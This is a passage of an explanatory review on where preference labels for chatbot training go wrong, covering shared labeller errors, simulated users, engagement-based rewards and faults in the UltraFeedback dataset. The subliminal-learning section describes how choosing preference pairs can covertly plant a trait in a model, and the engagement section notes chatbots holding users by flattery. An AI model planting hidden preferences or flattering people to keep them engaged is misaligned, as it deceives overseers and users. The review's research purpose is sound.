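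Keeping only the pairs on which all three labellers agree does not solve the problem. If their errors were independent, only 1.5% of the remaining labels would be wrong. With the shared errors, 13.8% would be wrong, slightly more than with a majority vote, because the filter removes many pairs that the majority labelled correctly but none that all three labelled incorrectly. In this example, the unanimous labels include most of the shared mistakes, though a developer might reasonably treat them as certain. Such overlapping errors may explain why combining judges helped so little in Frick and colleagues' tests.

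A policy can learn more from a labeller that makes different mistakes than from one that resembles it. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones for 15 language tasks, using 12 pairs of models. The stronger models improved from an average of 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%, and gained more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. They seem to have learned from the weaker models without copying all of their errors.

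### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A careful reader could in principle have found the errors described so far by looking at the answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. They made a teacher model prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same method passed on broadly harmful behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B among the models in which Cloud, Le and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared the same base model.

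That paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that saves computation by adding small sets of new parameters instead of changing all the existing ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer when ordinary training updated the whole model, which weakens that explanation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for Qwen2.5 7B, with some differences in the size of the effect. The effect therefore seems real, at least for simple traits such as a favourite animal.

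It also works through preference labels, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, demonstrated in a small test. A neutral student, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model acted as the judge and scored each continuation by

Δ = log P(numbers | "You love cats…") − log P(numbers | neutral instructions)

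The continuation with the highest Δ became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. After DPO on up to 30,000 pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than in a control model. With the preferred and rejected answers swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. The student had written all the numbers itself without any bias, so the information about cats could only have come from the choice of pairs and labels. The effect was similar for lions but weak for pandas, and a second round sometimes made it stronger.

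The test shows that such a channel exists, but ordinary labelling may transmit very little through it. Magistrali and colleagues chose the pairs to separate a cat-loving model from a neutral one. A labeller that picks the more helpful answer does no such calculation, and the team made only a preliminary attempt with judges that give verdicts in text. The student and judge also shared a base model, as they would if Alder's developer built the policy from Alder's base.

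The teacher and student may not need to share a base model when someone selects the data deliberately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference pairs whose preferred answer a teacher model favours more strongly under a chosen instruction. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the instructed trait in the student, and the effect carried over to different models. Someone who published a dataset could therefore plant a preference by choosing which pairs to include, without writing a suspicious sentence or reversing a label.

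### When repeated rounds help

Alder's developer could use the improved policy to write new answers, have them labelled and train again. In the most closed version of this loop, the same model writes and labels the answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them itself, then trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 judged that benchmark, so the gain was measured by a model outside the loop, but not by people. The trained model also became better at judging answers.

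It may seem odd that a model can improve without new information. One explanation is that it already gives good answers some of the time, and training makes them more frequent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If λ is the weight of the drift penalty and each round measures drift from the current model, the solution is

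new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. If Alder starts with probability 0.6 on the correct answer, "about 59%", and 0.4 on the wrong one, "exactly half", the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. If the starting probabilities are reversed, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.96 after three rounds. This loop makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy only on questions where its most likely answer is right.

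A loop can also stall because the judge stops improving. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this problem led to meta-rewarding, a later method in which the model also rates its own judgements and trains on those ratings. Meta-rewarding helps if a bad judgement is easier to recognize than a bad answer. It cannot correct a fact that the model gets wrong when answering, judging and rating its judgements. Progress also stops if all the answers to a prompt make the same mistake, because no pair then includes the correct version.

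### West-of-N

The quality of the labels depends heavily on which pairs the developer keeps. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) improved reward models by keeping only the best and worst of many answers to each prompt. They trained a first preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset, then had the policy write 64 answers to each of the remaining prompts. They used the preference model to compare these answers in a tournament and paired the best with the worst as a new training example. They then trained the final reward model on equal amounts of human-labelled and synthetic pairs.

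The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the best of 64 answers beat the original policy's answer, according to a separate model trained on held-out human choices.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with people | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
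| Plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs slightly reduced agreement with people, because the first model often misjudged close cases. Restricting the data to extremes removed most of those cases, and helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, or more. Pace and colleagues think this is partly because the policy wrote the new answers, whereas the human-labelled answers came from other models.

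They also prove that if the first model's probability for every pair is within ε of the true one, then as the number of answers grows, the chosen pair has at least a 1 − 2ε chance of being correctly ordered (80% when ε = 0.1). The proof assumes that some pair has an answer everyone would prefer, and that the error limit holds for every possible answer. The second condition is hard to meet, because a search through many answers tends to find those where the model's error is largest. The team saw no decline from this with up to 64 answers.

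Gains were larger when the first preference model was more accurate. Further rounds reduced agreement with the old human labels but improved the selection of the policy's new answers. Human judgements entered this loop through both the first preference model and the model that measured win rates. If Alder had supplied the first labels instead, the tournament would probably have ranked "exactly half" near the top and the rocking Moon near the bottom, and the filter would have treated the pair as especially reliable.

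### Model collapse and curated data

Repeated rounds can also reduce the variety of a model's output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output undergo "model collapse", losing rare kinds of content first. The loss can begin by chance. If 1% of answers mention the Moon's rocking, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a model trained only on that sample sees no examples of it.

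*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when each round added synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of managing the data. The 2024 setup is closer to that of developers who keep their human-written text and add to it. However, its experiments did not select the synthetic data for quality, and the paper leaves human filtering, such as that used in RLHF, to future work.

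Selection changes the outcome, because it pushes the data in a particular direction. Suppose that only 10% of a policy's answers say "exactly half", but Alder picks the better of two random answers each time and always prefers that claim. If p is the share making the claim, the next round's share is

1 − (1 − p)²

The share with the mistake rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97% after five rounds, even though the labeller considered the data chosen in each round to be better. If Alder preferred the correct claim, the same process would make that claim almost universal, and the loss of variety would be an improvement.

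Adding outside data slows both processes. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed source in which 10% of answers say "exactly half", the share levels off at about 32%. That prevents collapse, but the mistake is still about three times as common as it was at the start. A correct claim that started at 10% would also level off at about 32%, so the more a developer trusts the labeller, the less outside data they would want.

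A program can also provide the outside signal by running code or checking a calculation, and Alder could look up the Moon in an encyclopedia before labelling the pair. No such reference exists for preferences about tone, tact or how much detail a ten-year-old wants, so the developer has to ask people.

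## Simulated conversations compared with real users

A developer can have a chatbot write the user's messages as well as the answers and labels, so that no person takes part in the training conversation. Even if the labels are accurate, the policy may then learn to serve simulated users who behave differently from real ones.

### Conversations with a chatbot on both sides

Two projects from 2023 made simulated conversations common. In the Baize project, Xu and colleagues took questions from sites such as Quora and Stack Overflow and had ChatGPT write both sides of an entire conversation about each. For UltraChat, one of the sources of UltraFeedback's instructions, Ding and colleagues ran two copies of ChatGPT, one instructed to behave like a user and the other answering as usual. A developer can get preference data from such a conversation by stopping it at any turn, sampling two replies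 and having a labeller model pick the better one.

When one model writes both the user's and the assistant's turns, it already knows what the user means, so real misunderstandings are unlikely. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimulatorArena* that the user and the assistant need different information, because otherwise the assistant could finish the task without consulting the user. Someone who asks about the Moon, for example, may forget to mention that the explanation is for a ten-year-old.

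### A reward for the whole conversation

Most reward models score one reply at a time. A question such as "Who is this for?" scores badly on that basis because it answers nothing, although it may lead to a better answer later. A simulated user allows a developer to reward the reply for what follows it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this as follows, shown here with the Moon question:

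1. The program gives the simulated user a goal that the policy cannot see, such as an explanation for a ten-year-old with something to try at home. The user opens by asking only why we always see the same side of the Moon.
2. The policy writes several replies. Reply A explains tidal locking, and reply B asks who the explanation is for.
3. From each reply, the program continues the conversation several times for a few more turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user.
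4. It scores each conversation by

   R = task score + judge's score − min(λ · tokens, 1)

The reward for a reply is the average of R over the simulated continuations. In R, the task score measures how well the result meets the goal, for example whether code passes its tests. A language model judges how engaging the conversation was, and the last term penalizes length.

Suppose reply A's simulated continuations average 0.4 for the task and 0.3 from the judge, with a length penalty of 0.5. Reply B's average 0.8 and 0.7, with a penalty of 0.4. Adding the two scores and subtracting the penalty gives rewards of 0.2 for A and 1.1 for B, so B becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair. PPO can also use the rewards directly. This method doesn't need a separate reward model, but each reward requires several simulated conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation.

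Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original, or the original with instructions to ask questions. Each person used one assistant for at least eight turns. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original.

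The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. A simulated user who patiently answers every question would encourage this habit, though the study did not test whether that was the cause.

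### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that chatbots make easier customers than people do. They used τ-bench, which tests how an assistant handles airline and shop requests, and had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a mathematics problem or a document with one of nine assistants, then simulated conversations on the same tasks. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, compared simulated messages with those in public collections of real conversations. In all three studies, one of the simulators was GPT-4o instructed to act as a user.

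| Measure | Real users | GPT-4o as user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, mathematics tutoring | 15.5 | 87.6 | Dou and colleagues |
| Words per message, writing a document | 32.6 | 77.5 | Dou and colleagues |
| Short messages, customer service | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
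| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 94.0 | 74.4 | Naous and colleagues |

When the simulators sounded uncertain, they were mostly being polite. GPT-4o would write that it might want to return an item "if that's okay", even when its instructions were clear. Real customers were vague because they left out details such as order numbers until the assistant asked, whereas simulators tended to supply everything in the first message. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators politely tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours by matching words, so the figures for complaints and changes of approach are approximate.

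Simulated users are also easily led. When Naous and colleagues had an assistant say it could not answer a question and suggest another topic, GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original request only 71% of the time. Chatbots playing users rarely end a conversation. The team compared their endings with real ones using the F1 score, which is 100 when a model stops exactly where people did and falls when it stops too early or too late. Four prompted chatbots scored between 1 and 15.

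These habits make assistants look better than they are. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A conversation-level reward that includes a chatbot's rating of the experience may be inflated in the same way.

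Checking the outcome automatically does not solve this. Among conversations that τ-bench's check marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and they considered 33% of its successes to be failures or only partial successes. The check requires one exact final state of the database, and later audits found errors in some of the tasks.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing, and proposes combining two simulators with complementary behavior as a first remedy. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares people and simulated users in almost identical conversations and finds both similarities and significant differences.

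### Better instructions and purpose-trained users

The simplest remedy is to describe a particular person to the simulator. Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of what the user knew, what they wanted and how they wrote. In tutoring, this shortened its messages from about 90 words to 23.5. They then had GPT-4o rate the assistants in the simulated conversations and compared its ratings with people's, grouping conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type. Profiles raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

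This is the best evidence in favour of simulated users, at least for ranking assistants. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater, because GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Simulating the user therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in tutoring and more in document writing. But the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, and a developer with a new product would have no such conversations.

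Instructions can also make a simulation less realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Naous and colleagues trained a model to play the user instead. Using 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection, they trained it to predict the person's next message rather than the chatbot's. GPT-4o summarized what each person wanted, and the model received this summary as its goal. It also learned to produce a marker where the person had stopped writing. The model, UserLM-8b, scored 63.5 on ending conversations and kept to its original request 95% of the time. A detector of machine-written text gave its messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and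 at most 3% for the prompted chatbots.

When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user on programming and mathematics problems, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but no human users took part in those tests, so the assistant's score with real users is unknown. In 44% of conversations, UserLM-8b added requirements that were not in the original task, such as a particular function name. It may also have left out some information the assistant needed.

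A simulated user that is harder to serve is not necessarily more realistic. In the customer-service study, success rates were lower with all four purpose-trained simulators than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It scored 62.0 for overall similarity to people, compared with 76.0 for the best prompted chatbot, DeepSeek-V3.1, and 92.7 when people were compared with one another.

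UserLM-8b's training conversations may explain why it did well in one study and badly in the other. WildChat users bring their own questions to a general chatbot, whereas τ-bench customers have order numbers and strict instructions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with 1,000 real conversations across 16 kinds of chatbot use, and it also suggests that each field may need its own simulator.

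### Whether the training carries over to people

The most direct test is to change only the simulated user during training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using reinforcement learning to train copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators. Two language models, given the user's goal, scored each simulated conversation of up to five turns. The simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, either prompted to play a user or trained further on WildChat users' messages.

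The team tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real requests, each with a checklist. They also tested three versions with 283 people, who wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
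| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-play with varied personas | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training with the plain role-player therefore brought no measurable benefit to people. In a direct comparison, people preferred the assistant trained with the realistic simulator to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%).

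A developer who tested only with the role-player would have missed this. In those tests, the assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the realistic simulator scored 88.7. When tested with the realistic simulator, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it has not trained with is therefore an easy way to spot possible problems, but it does not replace testing with people.

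Using a larger model to play the user did not clearly help; the checklist score with a 32-billion-parameter role-player was 59.2%. Enlarging the trained simulator to the same size raised its score from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger trained simulator imitates real users more closely, while a stronger chatbot writes more fluently but no more like a person.

WildBench favours the trained simulator somewhat, because its requests come from the same collection as the simulator's training data. That may be one reason the assistant beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time on WildBench but only 58.1% with people. The gains were largest in creative writing and editing. There was no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

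CollabLLM also used a role-player and did improve people's experience, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared the whole CollabLLM method with an untrained model, and their reward included task success and a length penalty. Suh and colleagues relied on judges' scores alone and isolated the effect of the simulator. A good conversation-level reward may help even when the simulated user is unrealistic, and a more realistic simulated user might have increased CollabLLM's gains.

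The trained simulator still depends on people, whose contribution is now the messages they wrote while using a chatbot, with no ratings.

### What models expect readers to like

Simulators can also be wrong about which answers people reward. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (September 2026) compared what language models treat as a popular answer with votes on the question-and-answer platforms Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. Famous questions attract more votes than obscure ones, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the ranks into four levels of engagement.

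The controlled comparison used 900 questions, each with one real answer at each level of popularity. DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama models then wrote an answer to each question for each level. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every answer on logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readable, striking or quotable wording). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.87 to 0.94.

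The table shows how strongly each quality rose with the level of engagement, as a Spearman correlation. The model's answers here are DeepSeek's.

| Answers | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, subjective questions | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Model's, subjective questions | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Real, objective questions | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Model's, objective questions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

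When a model wrote answers meant to get more votes, it added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, but real answers with more of these were not more popular. Zhang and colleagues call this "logic overbinding". The model also exaggerated affect and expression, but by less. In real answers, the correlations with popularity are all small, so readers seem to have been nearly indifferent to explicit reasoning rather than put off by it.

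A program trained to predict engagement from the models' answers failed on real answers. Its correlation with the true ranking was 0.95 on the models' answers but −0.07 on real ones. When the program was trained on real answers instead, its correlation on the models' answers was 0.76.

In the test closest to preference labelling, four chatbots ranked the real answers directly. Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.18 with the votes, and the correlations for the other three were between −0.13 and 0. A labeller model would therefore have been a poor guide to what was popular on these sites. A predictor using the scores for logic, affect and expression reached a correlation of 0.36.

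### Removing the excess explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called Ontology-Masked Reasoning Autoencoding (OMRA). A language model finds passages that over-explain, such as numbered steps, explicit transitions and sentences that spell out how evidence supports a claim. OMRA blanks out these passages, and a model fills the gaps more briefly while keeping the answer's position and facts. OMRA then checks for any excess explanation that remains.

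Averaged over the four model families, OMRA reduced the measured difference between the models' answers and real ones by 54.4%. For DeepSeek, OMRA reduced it by 74.9%, while simply asking for shorter answers reduced it by 33.8%, even though the two methods produced answers of about the same length. Three outside models checked 200 of the rewritten answers and flagged about 7% for unsupported additions.

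The same DeepSeek model chose which passages to remove and scored the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model scores logic. The method also edits answers after a model has written them and leaves the preference labels unchanged, so a reward model trained on the original labels would still give higher scores to explanation.

The study's human test complicates its main finding. One hundred students compared AI answers with real ones and chose which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the uncorrected AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%. The rate was 67.4% with OMRA, but the 95% intervals overlap (52.0% to 68.3% without OMRA and 59.0% to 74.8% with it), so the improvement is uncertain.

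Models can thus misjudge how people vote and still write answers that people choose in a side-by-side comparison. Votes also depend on when an answer was posted, who posted it and how the site ranks answers. Comparing answers to the same question removes only some of these influences, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat votes as a direct measure of preference.

### Labels from what users do

If simulated users are unreliable and paid raters expensive, a company with a popular chatbot can take labels from its own users' behaviour. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and companions, did this in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe three ways to label a reply automatically:

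- **Continuation.** In a conversation with N replies, the last K count as bad and the earlier ones as good.
- **Retries.** A reply counts as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one.
- **Stars.** A reply counts as good if the user gave it enough stars out of four. The app asks for a rating on 5% of replies.

The company had 50 million partial conversations to learn from. It trained small reward models on these labels and used best-of-n to choose among a 6-billion-parameter chatbot's replies. In live tests against the same chatbot without a reward model, the average conversation was up to 70% longer, and over 30% more new users were still using the app after a month. Each tenfold increase in training data lengthened conversations by about another 11% of their original length.

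These are strong results from real users, but they measure how much people use the app. If a parent asks why we always see the same side of the Moon and leaves after getting a clear explanation, the continuation rule with K = 1 labels that explanation as bad, but it would label a confusing reply as good if the parent had to ask again. CollabLLM's reward instead penalizes long conversations, and its developers counted saved time as a success.

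Even in an app people use for company, a longer conversation may not be better for them. A chatbot can hold someone's attention by entertaining them, flattering them or making it awkward to leave, and the label is the same in each case. Retention has the same weakness, because people return to things that help them and to things they wish they could stop using. A developer who treated engagement as the true measure of quality would replace the labeller model's bias with another, which optimization would amplify in the same way.

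Asking users to choose between two replies avoids some of this, and ChatGPT already does so occasionally. The users know what they meant by their own question, but nobody checks whether they read both replies. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose measuring each user's care by drawing the two replies from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better. If p is the probability that a careful person prefers A's reply, they assume that a given user chooses it with probability

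P(choose A) = ½ + η · (p − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. This is equivalent to the earlier model of random errors, with η = 1 − 2e. If careful people prefer A 70% of the time on average, a user who picks A in 60 of 100 comparisons has an estimated η of 0.5. The method estimates η for every user and keeps only the labels from attentive users.

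Judging how attentive a user is from their choices requires a fair number of choices per user. Someone clicking at random has about a 6% chance of picking model A at least 14 times out of 20. It also requires an outside estimate of how much better A is than the other model, because an attentive user comparing two similar models and a careless user comparing two very different ones can produce the same record. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to provide this estimate.

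The filter removes random errors but can add bias. A careful reader who prefers model B's shorter replies would choose A about half the time or less, and so look careless. Dropping that user's labels would move the reward model towards the tastes of the majority and of the experts who set the standard. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their questions differ. This could help if people with unusual tastes also ask different questions, but not if they ask the same questions as everyone else.

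## What datasets and labelling work show in practice

A careless paid rater can click at random, which is all a careless app user can do, or paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The dataset then records that choice as a human judgement. Few experiments test for this. The evidence comes from journalists, people who reuse published datasets and companies that monitor their own traffic, and its reliability varies.

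### Raters who use chatbots

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for the news site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI's projects had been fired for using AI to do the work. The report draws on internal documents and three anonymous contractors. Two of them said people had been fired for it, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they described as their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

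Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. One document forbids these reviewers to use detection programs such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. It also forbids them to use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. It tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person concerned, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

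Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a firm that hires people to train AI models. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The documents and Mercor's statement leave little doubt that raters use chatbots and that firms dismiss some of them. It is unclear how common this is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. A count of dismissals would leave out raters who hide their chatbot use well, and it may include honest workers whose style looks suspicious. Most of the signs appear in written comments, so a rater who clicks the answer a chatbot chose and then writes the comment unaided is hard to detect.

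The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from an older study of a writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

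That range comes from a few dozen workers on one task, which was unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot because a chatbot can write a summary in seconds. Choosing between two short answers is already quick, so a rater saves less time by asking a chatbot. The rater saves more when the answers are long or the work includes writing a critique, as on some of OpenAI's projects. The estimate is therefore a reason for caution about paid online work in general, but it doesn't measure the share of false labels in a preference dataset.

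### How copied labels distort a human baseline

Copied labels make a chatbot appear to agree with people more than it does. Suppose a labeller model agrees with genuine human choices at rate a and with copied ones at rate c, and that a fraction f of the "human" labels are copies. Then

observed agreement = (1 − f)·a + f·c

With a = 65%, c = 95% and f = 30%, the observed rate is 74%. The agreement between two supposed people rises too, but by less. If two genuine raters agree 63% of the time, and two copied labels match 95% of the time, the rate for two randomly chosen labels is

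0.7² × 63% + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 65% + 0.3² × 95% = 67%

The labeller's lead over a typical rater has grown from 2 points to 7, although neither has become a better judge. The distortion is smaller if the raters used a chatbot whose preferences differ from the labeller's.

Copying also weakens corrections that rely on a small human sample. Suppose the labeller overvalues length by 0.5, honest raters don't overvalue it at all, and 30% of the human sample is copied from the labeller. The sample would then appear to overvalue length by about 0.15, so a developer would measure an excess of only 0.35 and leave the other 0.15 in the training data. The same contamination would make policies trained on human and synthetic labels look more alike than they are.

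Older datasets offer some protection against raters copying their labels from a chatbot. OpenAI collected its summary and WebGPT comparisons before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic did the same with its HH-RLHF comparisons. Google's side-by-side test took its human training labels from public datasets of the same period, so copying cannot explain why human and synthetic labels did equally well there. The people who judged the finished policies in that test worked later, when they could have asked a chatbot. Studies with newer raters need some check on how the raters worked, and an unenforced rule against using AI is a weak check.

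Cox also spoke to a contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies and disliked the work. The contractor sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The algebra for random errors is consistent with that doubt. If 5% of labels are random and another 2% are deliberately reversed, the overall flip rate is 4.5%, and a true reward gap of 1 shrinks only to about 0.9. Copied chatbot verdicts do more lasting harm at the same rate because they are all biased in the same direction.

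### Two faults in UltraFeedback

Errors can also enter a label after the labeller has assigned it. In late 2023 Argilla, which makes data annotation software, sorted UltraFeedback by the overall score out of ten recorded with each GPT-4 critique and read some of the highest-scoring answers. Many had a score of 10 but a scathing critique. Most likely, the program that processed GPT-4's replies had stored scores of 1 as 10.

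Argilla counted about 2,000 affected examples, or roughly 3% of the prompts if each came from a different prompt. The effect depended on how developers turned the scores into pairs. Hugging Face had trained Zephyr-7B-beta with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was always the one with the highest overall score, so an answer with a false 10 would nearly always be preferred. If Alpaca's answer about the Moon had earned a 1 for claiming that the Moon does not spin, the error would have ranked it above a correct answer with a 9.

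Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on GPT-4's marks for four separate aspects, which the error did not affect. But if they ran their tests before correcting the data, the false 10s could partly explain why the version trained on overall marks was less accurate on the WebGPT comparisons (62.0% against 65.2%).

Argilla rebuilt the preference pairs from the four separate marks and trained its own model, Notus-7B, in much the same way as Zephyr. Notus scored about the same as Zephyr on MT-Bench and slightly higher on AlpacaEval, both of which use GPT-4 as the judge. The small change in scores suggests that a few per cent of badly wrong labels did little visible damage, as theory would predict, although neither benchmark was designed to detect such damage. The UltraFeedback team later corrected the overall marks in the published dataset.

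The second fault is that the dataset includes questions from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite people to repeat popular misconceptions. Cui and colleagues deliberately included all of them to teach truthfulness, and 811 are in the released dataset, about 1.3% of its prompts. They also used TruthfulQA to assess honesty, because its reference answers make it easier for the labeller to tell whether an answer's confidence is justified. Training a policy on the resulting pairs therefore trains it on the test questions, with labels that drew on the reference answers.

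This did not affect the UltraFeedback team's headline results, which came from other benchmarks. It became a problem when other developers trained on the dataset and reported TruthfulQA scores, as Hugging Face did for Zephyr. TruthfulQA was also on Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models, so anyone who trained on the unfiltered data gained an advantage there, knowingly or not. Argilla's cleaned version leaves these prompts out. Measuring how much they raised a particular model's score would require retraining the model without them.

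The cleaned versions keep GPT-4's judgements, so a pair it decided on length or confident tone still has the same label. Argilla could find the false 10s because the published dataset included the critiques alongside the scores. The same error would have been much harder to notice in a dataset that recorded only the winner of each pair.

### One company's chatbot as another's grader

A developer who wants labels from one of the strongest chatbots often has to get them from a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this covertly with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

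Most of that traffic seems to have had little to do with preference labels. Anthropic counts over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax and 3.4 million from Moonshot, mainly on programming, tool use and similar work. It mentions grading only for DeepSeek, with about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. In some of these, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a rubric, so that it "function[ed] as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

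Lambert doubts this helped DeepSeek much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantive experiment and suspects a small team was behind the effort. He considers it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading answers during a live training run, because the requests were spread over so many accounts. He takes the other two companies' use more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates their use at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the dataset of example answers for Olmo 3.

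DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a more substantial dataset for grading alone than for training a whole chatbot. UltraFeedback scored about 41,000 answers in its entire PPO run, and NVIDIA built a strong reward model from 10,000 human-rated examples. But Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges involved grading, or whether any of the grades were used in training a released model.

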